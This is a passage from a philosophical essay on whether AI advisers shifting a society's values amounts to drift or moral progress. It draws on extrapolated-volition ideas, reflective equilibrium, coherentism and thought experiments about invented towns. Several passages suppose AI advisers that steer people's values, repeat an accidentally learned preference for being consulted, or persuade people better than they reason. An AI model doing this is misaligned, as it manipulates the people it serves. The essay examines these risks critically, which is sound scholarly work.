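Premise 3 compares people's values with the values they would have reached over several decades if AI had never influenced them, and treats a large difference as a reason for concern. No control group could show what those values would have been. The premise is appealing because of the idea that people's values should be their own. Someone who holds a value she would never have reached by her own thinking may be living by a standard she would have rejected.

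### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not simply hand him box A, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone's values and proposes that an extremely powerful AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. These extrapolated wishes carry the most weight where they strongly agree across many people.

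Philosophers have developed similar theories for individuals. On Peter Railton's (1986) version, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her in her actual situation. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses a broader family of views, on which something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. Such theories explain how people can be mistaken about their own values even if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone wants. They could also explain why distance from idealised values matters. If a person's real values are the ones she would reach by thinking well, then she becomes more mistaken as she moves away from them.

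Premise 3, however, compares people's values with those they would have held without AI, which may not be the values good thinking would have produced. Tiredness, prejudice and bad reporting would have influenced their conclusions even without AI, so it is hard to see why anyone should defer to those conclusions. The conclusions they would have reached under ideal conditions deserve more deference, but ideal conditions need not exclude AI. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI extrapolates what people would want, and an AI adviser might well help people know more and think faster. Distance from unassisted reflection therefore matters only if people think better without AI than with it.

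People may also prefer to reflect with AI help. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow our own wishes about how to extrapolate. If a woman would rather think about euthanasia with an AI system than alone, her assisted conclusions represent her better by her own standards. Nearly everyone in Askham would say they prefer to think with AI, though forty years of AI advice helped to form that preference.

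### More than one place to end up

People have conflicting desires, habits and principles. We can't read their values from their brains, as we could read a goal that a programmer wrote into a robot, so the idealising process has to turn this mix into a set of values. On the views Carlsmith discusses, there is no independent right answer to check the result against, so a lot depends on which process we choose.

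To know all the facts, the person would need a mind far beyond a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong. The facts also do not settle how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions.

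If we let the person choose the process herself, she may be torn about that too, or choose one that fixes her present opinions before she has learned much. Asking her idealised self to choose is circular. It is also too weak a test, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful to whoever did it. People who have drifted together with their AI advisers will probably approve of how their values changed, and the people they would have become without AI would probably approve of how theirs did.

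David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised related problems for full-information theories. Sobel asked how one person could know what it is like to live each of the lives open to her. If she lives as a concert pianist first, she cannot then experience life in an Amish village as someone who has never known anything else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to remember them all at the end, and it is unclear why having all those memories together would make her a good judge. Rosati added that to appreciate every possible life, a person would need capacities and traits she does not have. Becoming fully informed might change her so much that her original self would have no reason to take the new person's advice.

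Chance may also affect where reflection leads. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer engineer Wei Dai lists the possibility that a person's reflection has no fixed end point, and that the outcome depends on the order in which she meets arguments or on whether she had a cup of coffee first. The simulated people in Freivogel's study and in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's often had several possible end points too. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He accepts that different ways of setting up the extrapolation might each reach their own self-consistent outcome, and doesn't much mind as long as each outcome would be good to live in. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes of combining humanity's "possible reflective equilibria", in the plural.

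So the baseline is probably a range of outcomes. Suppose we could rerun a town's history a hundred times and let its people think about animals without AI. They close their intensive farms in 60 of the runs and keep them in the other 40, and in none do they decide that a beetle matters more than a child. If they reach that view about beetles with AI advisers, it falls outside the range, and premise 3 gives us a reason to ask what happened. If they close the farms with AI advisers, they might well have done so anyway.

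But suppose we also rerun the history a hundred times with AI, and the town closes its farms every time. Each outcome is within the range, yet AI has settled a question that otherwise depended on chance. Perhaps the advisers gave people an argument that everyone finds convincing, or were biased towards one side. A measure of distance based only on where the town ended up will miss this influence.

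Unassisted reflection can lead to a range of possible values and still be unlikely to lead to some of them. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. Premise 3 loses its force only if unassisted reflection could have led to almost any values.

Even if the baseline were unique, people might not have to follow it. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that idealised self. What a person would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how much it matters.

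### Reflection has always had help

People don't work out their values alone. Children learn words like "fair" and "cruel" from adults, and writing lets people argue with authors who died centuries ago. Printing brought *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against slavery, to about 300,000 American buyers in its first year. Governments have used schools and radio to teach children both arithmetic and hatred of their neighbours. Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating what a person would decide "alone in a padded cell", because people become better partly through one another.

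"Unassisted" reflection can therefore only mean reflection with all the usual influences except AI, and some of those influences have little to do with good argument. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of Mormon polygamy in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their views on marriage might have been quite different without that pressure, but hardly anyone offers this as an argument against monogamy.

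AI differs from these influences in degree, not in kind. Tutors and priests also adapt to the individual, broadcasters and national curricula also reach millions of people, and politicians who commission polls also learn from the people they influence. A single AI system can do all three at once, which is new. This combination makes it easier for people to mistake their own opinions for independent support.

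Dai suggests another difference. AI training works best where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics and programming, and such feedback is scarce in philosophy. AI systems might therefore become good at persuading people of moral claims before they become good at judging which ones are justified. They might also give different answers to different people, and Dai wonders what xAI's model Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

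This is a serious worry, although Dai has also said that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. One of his correspondents thinks Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and better starting values than the general public. If that is right, people could reflect worse without AI. Some human advisers, such as demagogues, are also better at persuading than at reasoning, and people who reflect without AI are still exposed to them.

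Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no false statements or logical errors, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can see the conversion as brainwashing or as an insight she has been avoiding, and once she has read the book she will think it was an insight. Her problem would be the same if an AI system had written the book. To tell whether people learned something or lost their way, we need to know how the change came about, not just that AI was involved.

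### An island that kept slaves

Imagine a remote island called Merrow, where a third of the people are slaves. The free islanders believe that everyone owes obedience to those above them and care to those below, and their thinkers take this seriously. Over several generations, the free islanders ban whipping, forbid owners to sell children away from their mothers, and require owners to house slaves too old to work. Slavery itself continues, because an owner's duty of care presupposes that he owns someone. Suppose we know that, if left alone, the free islanders would have kept refining these rules and never abolished slavery.

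Then advisers arrive from elsewhere. They describe countries where paid workers do the farming. They write down what the slaves say about their own lives and read it aloud at public meetings. They ask why the care that owners owe their slaves should not include freeing them. After thirty years of argument, Merrow abolishes slavery. The advisers have led the free islanders far from where unaided reflection would have taken them, but few readers will count that against the islanders.

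A defender of premise 3 might reply that the islanders had not been reflecting properly, and that with full information and a clear head they would have reached abolition by themselves. Their values would then be far only from those they would actually have reached, not from those they would ideally have reached. That may be true, but the reply gives up unassisted reflection as the standard. It also assumes that ideal reflection leads slaveholders to abolition, and Carlsmith concedes that on idealising views some people could have terrible but perfectly coherent values without making any mistake by their own standards.

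It also matters whose reflection we count. The slaves of Merrow had objected to slavery all along, so the advisers moved the free islanders towards what a third of the population already thought. The baseline looked settled only because nobody had asked the slaves. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves, which not every group can do. The hens in Larkmoor could not protest, and a company might one day design digital minds that enjoy serving people and never complain. On such questions, human reflection may stay wrong for a very long time without outside help, and bad advice could go uncorrected for just as long.

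Merrow has parallels in history. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain, and argue that widespread moral agreement may therefore reflect pressure more than shared insight. This is a fair point, but abolition was still right even though some of those countries arrived at values they might not have reached on their own.

In the reverse case, a second island has no slavery, and equally fluent advisers persuade its people that some of them would be happier as property. The second island could end up just as far from its baseline as Merrow did. We have to rely on what we think about slavery to say which island has improved.

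AI advisers might also have delayed abolition on Merrow. Suppose the free islanders had been on course to abolish slavery in thirty years, but then began to consult assistants trained on their grandparents' writings. As in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistants might slow changes in their users' values. After thirty years, the islanders' values would be almost unchanged, but far from where unassisted reflection would have taken them. Distance from that baseline therefore differs from distance from a society's past values, and a society can go wrong because its values fail to change.

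Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be pleased that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage. He expects some feature of a good future to horrify people today in the same way.

Yudkowsky still thinks distance matters, but he measures it by how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wishes to the person she is now. Abolition is not very distant in this sense, because a free islander could follow the argument for it even if he hated the conclusion. Yudkowsky would more readily let very distant wishes block an action than justify one. Suppose our remote future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but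 probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

### Would everyone's reflection lead to the same place?

If good reflection led everyone to the same values, there would be only one ideal baseline, and distance from it would be strong evidence of error. Derek Parfit hoped for something like this, and compared the main traditions in moral philosophy to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

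MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is unlikely, even with the help of extremely capable AI. People today largely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both campaign for better hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, while the second might see little value in such minds because they hardly want anything.

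They also argue that people agree partly because they have not reflected for long. Two walkers who set out together in different directions are still close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison works only if nothing draws the walkers towards a common point. If Parfit is right about the mountain and everyone walks uphill, they will meet at the top however far they have to go.

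Past moral progress does little to settle this, because someone brought up with modern values will naturally see history as a path towards them. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations for the worldwide spread of liberal values, such as who won the major wars, what suits an industrial economy, and the advantages of fitting in with trading partners. None of these would keep improving values once circumstances changed.

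Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people would not act on them after learning them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, people have no common target, and each person's way of reflecting depends on her own choices, such as how far she is willing to move from her first intuitions. Two people who want as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it.

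This is a persuasive argument against exact agreement, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse need, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the available value. Premise 3 requires much less agreement. Two people who reach different theories of happiness through reflection can both rule out slavery, and a baseline that rules out slavery is already useful.

Optimists reply that a lot of moral disagreement is about facts, which AI could help to settle. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. In *Dialogue*, one speaker goes further and proposes that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural concept of goodness that any sufficiently capable mind could find. If so, AI advice might bring people closer to where ideal reflection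 leads. But models could also agree with one another, and with us, simply because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing. If human and AI values had drifted together into a stable equilibrium, people would still have the impression that their advisers had understood what goodness is.

Dai is uncertain whether moral facts exist and whether reflection converges, and thinks others should be too. In a comment on *Reminder*, a 2025 post about unsolved problems in ethics, he asks what someone's real values are if she has no interest in careful reflection and her apparent values can change drastically through ordinary contact with other people. "Where unassisted reflection would have led" may have no clear meaning for such a person, because she would not have reflected much and her values would have depended on whom she happened to meet. Elsewhere Dai says that the vast majority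 of people seem to lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. If he is right, unassisted reflection is a poor standard for most people, though he also fears that AI will make matters worse.

One reply to Dai's comment calls morality "real but under-defined", meaning that several answers to a moral question may be reasonable while others are clearly wrong. This fits the idea of a baseline that covers a range, and it suggests preserving several reasonable answers when people disagree. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* recommends a diversity of AI systems, with each trainer aiming for a more coherent version of their own morality, rather than a search for one that everyone would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining between groups with different values than in agreement. If joint drift led everyone to the same values, no such groups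 would be left to bargain.

### What a large distance calls for

Suppose a student who usually scores between 50% and 60% gets a new tutor and scores 95% in the next exam. The jump needs an explanation, but the mark alone does not show whether the tutor is excellent or gave her the answers. A score of 57% would not prove that she had worked honestly either.

Premise 3 is most defensible if we read it in the same way. When people's values lie well outside the range they would probably have reached without AI, we need to explain AI's influence on them. AI may have taught them something or misled them, so they are not necessarily wrong, and they could be wrong even if their values were closer to that range. This reading does not require a unique baseline or assume that people ever reflected without help. It also allows that Merrow was right to free its slaves.

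It does require a rough idea of the range, which will become harder to get. People who remember forming their values without AI will die, and historical records can show only what people thought before AI, not what they would have gone on to think without it. Isolated communities that avoid AI might help, but they would differ from everyone else in many other ways.

A good explanation for the change in Larkmoor might be that people found out what happened inside the farms and could no longer justify it. In Askham, it might be that people who took advice made fewer disastrous decisions. Either society might instead have changed because its advisers kept repeating a preference that an early version of them had picked up by accident.

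## Can coherence rank the rival systems after all?

A historian in Askham might search the advisers' old training records and find that an early version accidentally picked up a preference for being consulted, which its successors have repeated ever since. Askham's values looked about as coherent as Larkmoor's when the comparison covered only what people think about animals, advice and carelessness. It left out what they think about where those views came from. Some coherentists say a fair comparison has to include both. If they are right, premise 4 may be false, because coherence could rank the two societies after all.

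### Beliefs about where values came from

David Brink (1989) and Folke Tersman (2008) are coherentists of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think reflective equilibrium requires both moral beliefs and second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about how reliable one's other beliefs are. We can call this view comprehensive coherentism.

Such beliefs can cast doubt on values that seemed settled. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order and wording of the cases, even when they were experts on the topic. A philosopher who learns this and thinks order is morally irrelevant has a reason to distrust her own verdict about pushing the man off the footbridge.

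The historian's discovery would have a similar effect in Askham. People there would now believe three things:

1. It is wrong to decide anything important without consulting an adviser.
2. We believe this mainly because our advisers kept repeating an accidental preference.
3. Repeating a preference does not make it more likely to be right.

These beliefs are consistent, since a belief with a silly origin can still be true. But if 2 and 3 are correct, it would be a coincidence if 1 were correct too, and under BonJour's criteria an unexplained coincidence counts against a system. People could remove the coincidence by finding support for the rule that does not come from the advisers, or by giving up the rule. People in Larkmoor might instead discover that they changed their minds after seeing inside the farms, which would make their values fit together better. An outsider could then favour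 Larkmoor on grounds of coherence, without relying on any views about hens.

Tersman has also argued that when coherence is high enough, it is virtually impossible for one person to be justified in a belief while another is justified in its negation. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, mention this argument but leave open whether it succeeds, because it depends on contested assumptions about how closely beliefs are connected. Freivogel's simulations seem to count against it, since every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another. However, the simulated people had no beliefs about their own reliability, so they were not coherent in the demanding sense that comprehensive coherentists intend.

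But beliefs about reliability can drift too. Belief 2 is about history, so old records can show that it is true even if nobody in Askham likes it. Belief 3 is a standard of good thinking, and forty years with the advisers may have changed it. People might now think that because the advisers have so often been right about surgery and money, anything they keep repeating is probably wise, in which case the historian's discovery would *support* the rule.

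*Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022) describes an everyday version of this problem. A man thinks one job candidate is better than another because he is prejudiced, but he doesn't believe he is prejudiced. His opinion of the candidates coheres perfectly with his opinion of himself. The paper also reports an objection that many versions of reflective equilibrium let people reach it just by coming to believe that their principles and judgments cohere, whether or not they actually do. People in Askham would probably ask an adviser to check whether theirs cohere.

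Comprehensive coherentism can therefore expose drift that changed people's values but not their standards of evidence. It is much less useful if both changed together.

### Asking where two systems parted

Some philosophers are content to let several conflicting equilibria stand. T. M. Scanlon recommends that a person who meets someone in a different equilibrium trace both paths back to where they diverged. The two may have started from different judgments, considered different principles, or made different choices when a principle and a judgment clashed. At each point of divergence, she asks who chose better and whether she should revise her own view. If she is content with both paths, she can conclude that the two views are equally justified. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that verdict is no less objective than ranking one view above the other.

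Askham could examine its own past in this way. Perhaps most people there once thought that a competent adult may make her own mistakes, and dropped this judgment after a surgeon ignored an adviser and a child died. The historian can ask whether one death was a good reason to drop it, or only a reason to make surgeons ask for advice. If she decides that people overreacted, she has found something wrong with Askham's values. But she found it by judging one step in how those values changed, without help from the coherence of the finished system. Scanlon would probably agree, because he denies that a conscientious search for equilibrium is enough to justify someone in accepting the result.

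Catherine Elgin, another pluralist, adds the restriction that people need a reason to give up judgments that seemed plausible at the outset. Without this restriction, she warns, beliefs may support one another only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She still expects several systems to pass.

Beisbart and Brun defend a similar view and cite a dispute in physics as a parallel. Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory are rival accounts of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Each does better by some standards, and physicists have found it hard to choose between them. Beisbart and Brun think it would be odd to invent a new theory of justification just to break such ties.

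Physicists can leave a tie unresolved for decades, but people in Askham have to decide this week how to treat a neighbour who married without asking anyone. Elgin's presumption may not help them much either, because it favours whatever people found plausible when they began to reflect. On Merrow, that would have included slavery. In Askham, what it favours depends on whether we start from before the advisers came or from the childhood of someone who grew up with them.

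Pluralists can accept most of premise 4. They think coherence eliminates many systems but leaves several, and that people must then choose among those that remain on other grounds or accept that none is best. They deny that this would be a disaster.

### Caligula without a mistake

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the relevant facts, and none of his other values conflicts with this aim. Is he making a mistake?

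Sharon Street argues that coherence cannot rank the rival systems. She defends Humean constructivism, on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts, and not on any further moral truth. So if torturing people really does follow from ideal Caligula's values, he has conclusive reason to do it. Everyone else can have conclusive reason to stop him, because their values are different.

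If fully coherent values are right for the person who holds them, coherentists can answer the objection that values might be coherent and still wrong. But as Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out, few philosophers accept this view, because torture seems wrong whatever anyone believes about it, and the view allows torture to be wrong for one person and not for another.

Street accepts that such a Caligula is possible and tries to make the possibility less shocking. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) notes that part of her reply is to set linguistic intuitions aside. It sounds absurd to say that anyone has a reason to torture, but this may not show that Caligula has violated a standard that binds him. A constructivist can add that no actual tyrant is like this. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually also want friends, fear disgrace, or love a daughter, so their cruelty can threaten other things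 they value.

Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, hope to rule out Caligula. They think anyone who values anything is committed to certain moral judgments, whatever else they value. If they are right, a fully coherent torturer is conceptually impossible, and coherence does much more to rank value systems than premise 4 allows. Street, who uses Caligula as her test case, thinks their arguments fail.

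If Street is right, people in Larkmoor have reason to protect hens and people in Askham have reason to consult their advisers, and neither society is closer to the truth. People in both societies may still make mistakes. If the advisers give bad advice about surgery, people in Askham are wrong by their own standards, since they care about being careful with other people's lives. A woman there who still privately wants to choose her own husband may also have reasons that her neighbours lack.

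The view is stranger when applied to change over time. People who first adopted the rule only because an adviser kept repeating it were mistaken by their own standards, if nothing else they valued supported it. Forty years later, their other values have shifted to fit the rule, and holding it is no longer a mistake. Apparently, a value can become right because people were wrong about it for long enough. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* makes the related complaint that constructivism does not let us evaluate the distant past or future. People who want to know whether their grandchildren's values will be better than their own would learn only that each generation may be right by its own standards.

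Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, gives a larger role to how people have developed morality together through history. This might let a constructivist say more about a society than about Caligula, who reasons alone. But the advisers in Askham took part in that history, so someone would still have to decide whether their part counts.

### A lottery with unknown odds

Moral realists think there is a truth about how to treat hens and advisers that doesn't depend on what anyone values, so one of the two societies may be closer to it even if both are equally coherent. Explaining how anyone could tell which society is closer is much harder.

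Street supports this point with a lottery analogy, which the blog post *moral lottery* (2011) quotes at length. Besides Caligula, we can imagine coherent people who care only about counting blades of grass or clasping their hands, and countless others. If moral truth is independent of all of them, she asks why we should think that we are the ones who see it. Unless we have a reason that does not beg the question, thinking so is like insisting that we have won the New York Lottery. She concludes that "in all probability we didn't win".

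The post replies that the main problem with the lottery analogy is the odds. In a real lottery, everyone knows that each ticket has the same chance, but nobody has shown that Caligula's values are as likely to be true as more familiar ones. A realist who is sure that pain is bad will not grant that they are. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that David Enoch argues similarly about evolution. Evolution probably disposed people to think that survival is good and pain is bad, and because both beliefs are true, it pushed people in roughly the right direction. Critics who say that evolution distorts moral judgment also have to rely on moral beliefs, because they need some idea of what undistorted judgment would be.

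This is a reasonable reply to someone who doubts every moral belief at once, but it does not help with Larkmoor and Askham, because both can use it. People in Askham can say that the advisers taught them to seek advice, that seeking advice is right, and that the advisers therefore taught them well. To favor one society, realists need evidence that its judgments were more reliable to begin with. Coherence might seem to provide that evidence, since we often believe unreliable witnesses when their stories agree.

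### What agreement can add

C. I. Lewis thought agreement could strengthen reports that were already slightly credible, but not worthless ones. BonJour disagreed in 1985, holding that enough agreement among truly independent witnesses would make them believable even if each deserved no trust alone. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that, on a natural reading of "independent", Lewis was right about two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims.

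A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the witness is to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we fix whether the claim is true, one witness's report does not affect the chance of the other's. In that case, we multiply the odds that the claim is true by each report's ratio. If the claim starts at a probability of 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1. A report with a ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 1, and a second report with the same ratio makes them 9 to 1.

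| Agreeing reports | Probability, ratio of 3 | Probability, ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

A witness with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally likely to make a report whether it is true or false, so the report is no evidence either way. Multiplying the ratios for any number of such reports still gives 1, so their coherence adds nothing. At the other extreme, as Olsson notes, coherence also adds nothing to reports that are certain to be true.

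Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, explains why people find this hard to believe. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and twenty independent witnesses, any of whom may be a liar, all name Smith. Their agreement seems to show that Smith did it. But a witness whose report leaves Smith's probability at 0.1 is less reliable than she sounds. Since there are nine ways to lie and only one way to tell the truth, she must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. If we instead consider both equally likely, her report is quite useful. Assuming that liars pick one of the nine wrong names at random, it raises Smith's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second such report raises it to 0.9.

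Roche concludes that coherentists need coherence to work only when we don't know how reliable people are, and that the Huemer-Olsson result does not show that it fails in that case. This is a good defence for questions with many wrong answers, but it does not work for a question with two possible answers, such as whether Askham's rule is right. A witness who is equally likely to be always right or always wrong about a yes-or-no question has a ratio of 1, so on such questions a witness of unknown reliability is no better than one with no credibility.

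Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, identifies agreement on incidental details as another exception. If two witnesses who have never met both mention that Smith wore one green glove, their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Similarly, in ethics, two isolated cultures might forbid lying but allow the same six odd exceptions, though similar living conditions might explain this as well as moral insight would.

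### Huemer changes his mind

Huemer later withdrew his argument against coherentism. As he explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, coherentists need independence only to rule out cases in which one witness copies another. They can therefore replace conditional independence with the weaker condition that, given that the first witness has named John, the second is more likely to agree if John is guilty than if he is innocent. Agreement can then raise the probability of John's guilt even if neither report would change it alone.

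This has the unwelcome consequence that John's guilt also becomes more likely if neither witness names him. Huemer's solution is to redefine a report with no credibility of its own as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness *fails to agree*.

The table compares the two proposals, using invented numbers that satisfy Huemer's conditions. The prior probability that John is guilty is 50%. If he is guilty, there is a 30% chance that both witnesses name him, a 20% chance that only the first does, a 20% chance that only the second does, and a 30% chance that neither does. If he is innocent, those chances are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% in the first proposal, and 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% in the second.

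| What the detective learns | Weaker independence only | New definition as well |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses name John | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only one names him | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Neither names him | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| One names him, and she has not asked the other | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The new definition gives sensible answers in the first three rows. But in the last row, one report raises the probability of guilt to 0.63 before the detective hears from anyone else. She has reason to expect that the second witness may agree, and agreement would be evidence of guilt. Lewis could fairly say that such a witness had some credibility all along. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, and claims only that probability theory does not refute it.

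Even when reports are credible, more coherence does not always mean a better chance of truth. In an example from Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, which Olsson retells, a detective has strong evidence against Mr Dunnit, but a trustworthy witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time of the crime. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but the whole set is less likely to be true, because it includes an extra claim that could be false. Olsson objects that we should compare sets of beliefs given that someone holds them, not bare sets of claims. But later theorems show that, on standard assumptions, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two otherwise equal sets is more likely to be true.

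Huemer rejects an assumption behind those theorems, that coherence depends only on the content of what people say. Two witnesses who each accuse John are more convincing than one who accuses him twice, although the content is the same. If Huemer is right, a useful measure of coherence has to consider who is speaking and where they got their views. That change is sensible, but it means that inspecting Askham's values would not be enough to tell how much their coherence supports them.

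For ethics, the question is whether any moral judgments start with a ratio above 1. Beisbart and Brun think some do. They require some of the commitments in a reflective equilibrium to have credibility of their own, and suggest that normal people are reasonably good at recognising which do. Everyone except a sceptic, they add, has to assume something like this. The assumption is easier to make about people in general than about a population whose sense of what is credible may have drifted. Even if it holds, the judgments must also be independent, which is doubtful when people and AI systems learn from one another.

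### If moral truths do not form a neat system

So far, realists have assumed that the truth is coherent. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) questions whether this holds for values. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things form a connected web and lies do not fit into it. If so, a language model could use the connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

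Queloz borrows an illustration from Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone notes that there is exactly one cross, that it is not in the top or bottom row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. A reader can infer from these notes that the right-hand column is empty. Facts about the physical world often support one another like this, so when witnesses conspire to lie, their story eventually conflicts with something the detective knows, and she can usually expose them.

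Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think moral truths are different. (Their pluralism is about values, whereas Scanlon's and Elgin's is about justified views.) They hold that there are many distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. Honesty may require a man to tell his friend that her novel is bad, while kindness requires him to keep quiet. He need not have made a mistake, unlike someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris. He has to decide which value matters more here, but if he chooses kindness, honesty still matters, and he may reasonably regret keeping quiet.

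If this is right, coherence is weaker evidence in ethics than in science, and a very tidy set of values might be a warning sign. Nobody in Askham seems to regret the loss of independence. That may be because people there have resolved the conflict between independence and care, or because they have stopped noticing one side of it. Queloz similarly argues that if values really conflict, AI developers distort them by filtering a model's moral requirements to make them consistent.

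Queloz does not refute utilitarians, who deny that there are many basic values. And conflicting values need not produce contradictory beliefs. Someone can consistently believe that honesty counts in favour of telling the friend, that kindness counts against it, and that kindness matters more this time. So value pluralists can still treat contradictions as mistakes, but they can no longer justify preferring a system on the grounds that a few principles explain everything in it.

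That loss matters because the preference for a few far-reaching principles did much to reduce the number of rival systems in Freivogel's simulations. If that preference is a poor guide to moral truth, there may be more rival systems and less basis for ranking them.

### How much of premise 4 survives

For a comprehensive coherentist, premise 4 is false of any society that knows how it got its values and has kept sound standards for judging that history. The premise is true, or close to true, of a society whose standards have drifted too. Scanlon and Elgin can accept it for the systems that survive careful reflection, though they would expect people to learn something by asking where those systems diverged.

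Street's constructivism leaves the premise true but changes its importance. Coherence can still show that muddled values need work, but it can't rank two fully coherent systems because no such ranking exists. Whether a change from one to the other counts as drift or progress then depends on whose values we use to judge it.

Realists need the premise most, since they think there is a right answer that coherence could miss. They can still treat coherence as some evidence, provided that some moral judgments are credible to begin with and do not all come from one source. Coherence is weaker evidence if value pluralists are also right. Askham's historian should ask how people there came to agree before she takes comfort in how well their values fit together.

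## Conditions on how the values were reached

Askham's historian has already learned that an early adviser accidentally picked up a preference for being consulted, which is part of how people there came to agree. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that would let her use facts like this to assess the values. Ideally, a society would meet all of the conditions if it had made moral progress and fail at least one if its values had merely drifted.

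### Steps that make sense in only one direction

When two outlooks conflict deeply, they rarely share a standard that could settle which is better. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor suggests looking at the move from one to the other instead. Sometimes we can describe the move from the old outlook to the new one as a gain in understanding, but cannot tell an equally plausible story about the move back. Taylor thinks this asymmetry is a good reason to prefer the new outlook.

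He takes the idea from Alasdair MacIntyre (2012), in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977. Suppose, for example, that a man believes his employers value him highly, and then they suddenly fire him. To recover from this kind of crisis, he needs a new account of his situation that also explains why the old one convinced him. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes the essay's main analogy between a person in crisis, such as Hamlet returning to the Danish court, and a community of researchers whose theories are failing.

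Taylor's chief example comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they had to explain what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. They knew this was a problem and searched for an answer without success. Galileo held that steady motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why their search had failed.

Taylor thinks some moral changes have the same structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, crowds watched executioners torture criminals to death. The spectators thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime had upset an order built into the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost their reason for overriding their concern about pain.

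Larkmoor's change may fit this pattern. Suppose its people already punished cruelty to dogs before the advisers arrived, but could never say why pigs were different. Their new values remove the need to justify that difference, and the walls around the farms explain why they had overlooked the problem. If they went back, they would have to explain why a pig's pain had stopped mattering. But reopening the farms would also solve a problem, because poor families could afford eggs again. The asymmetry is therefore clearer for the belief that animal pain matters than for the decision to close the farms.

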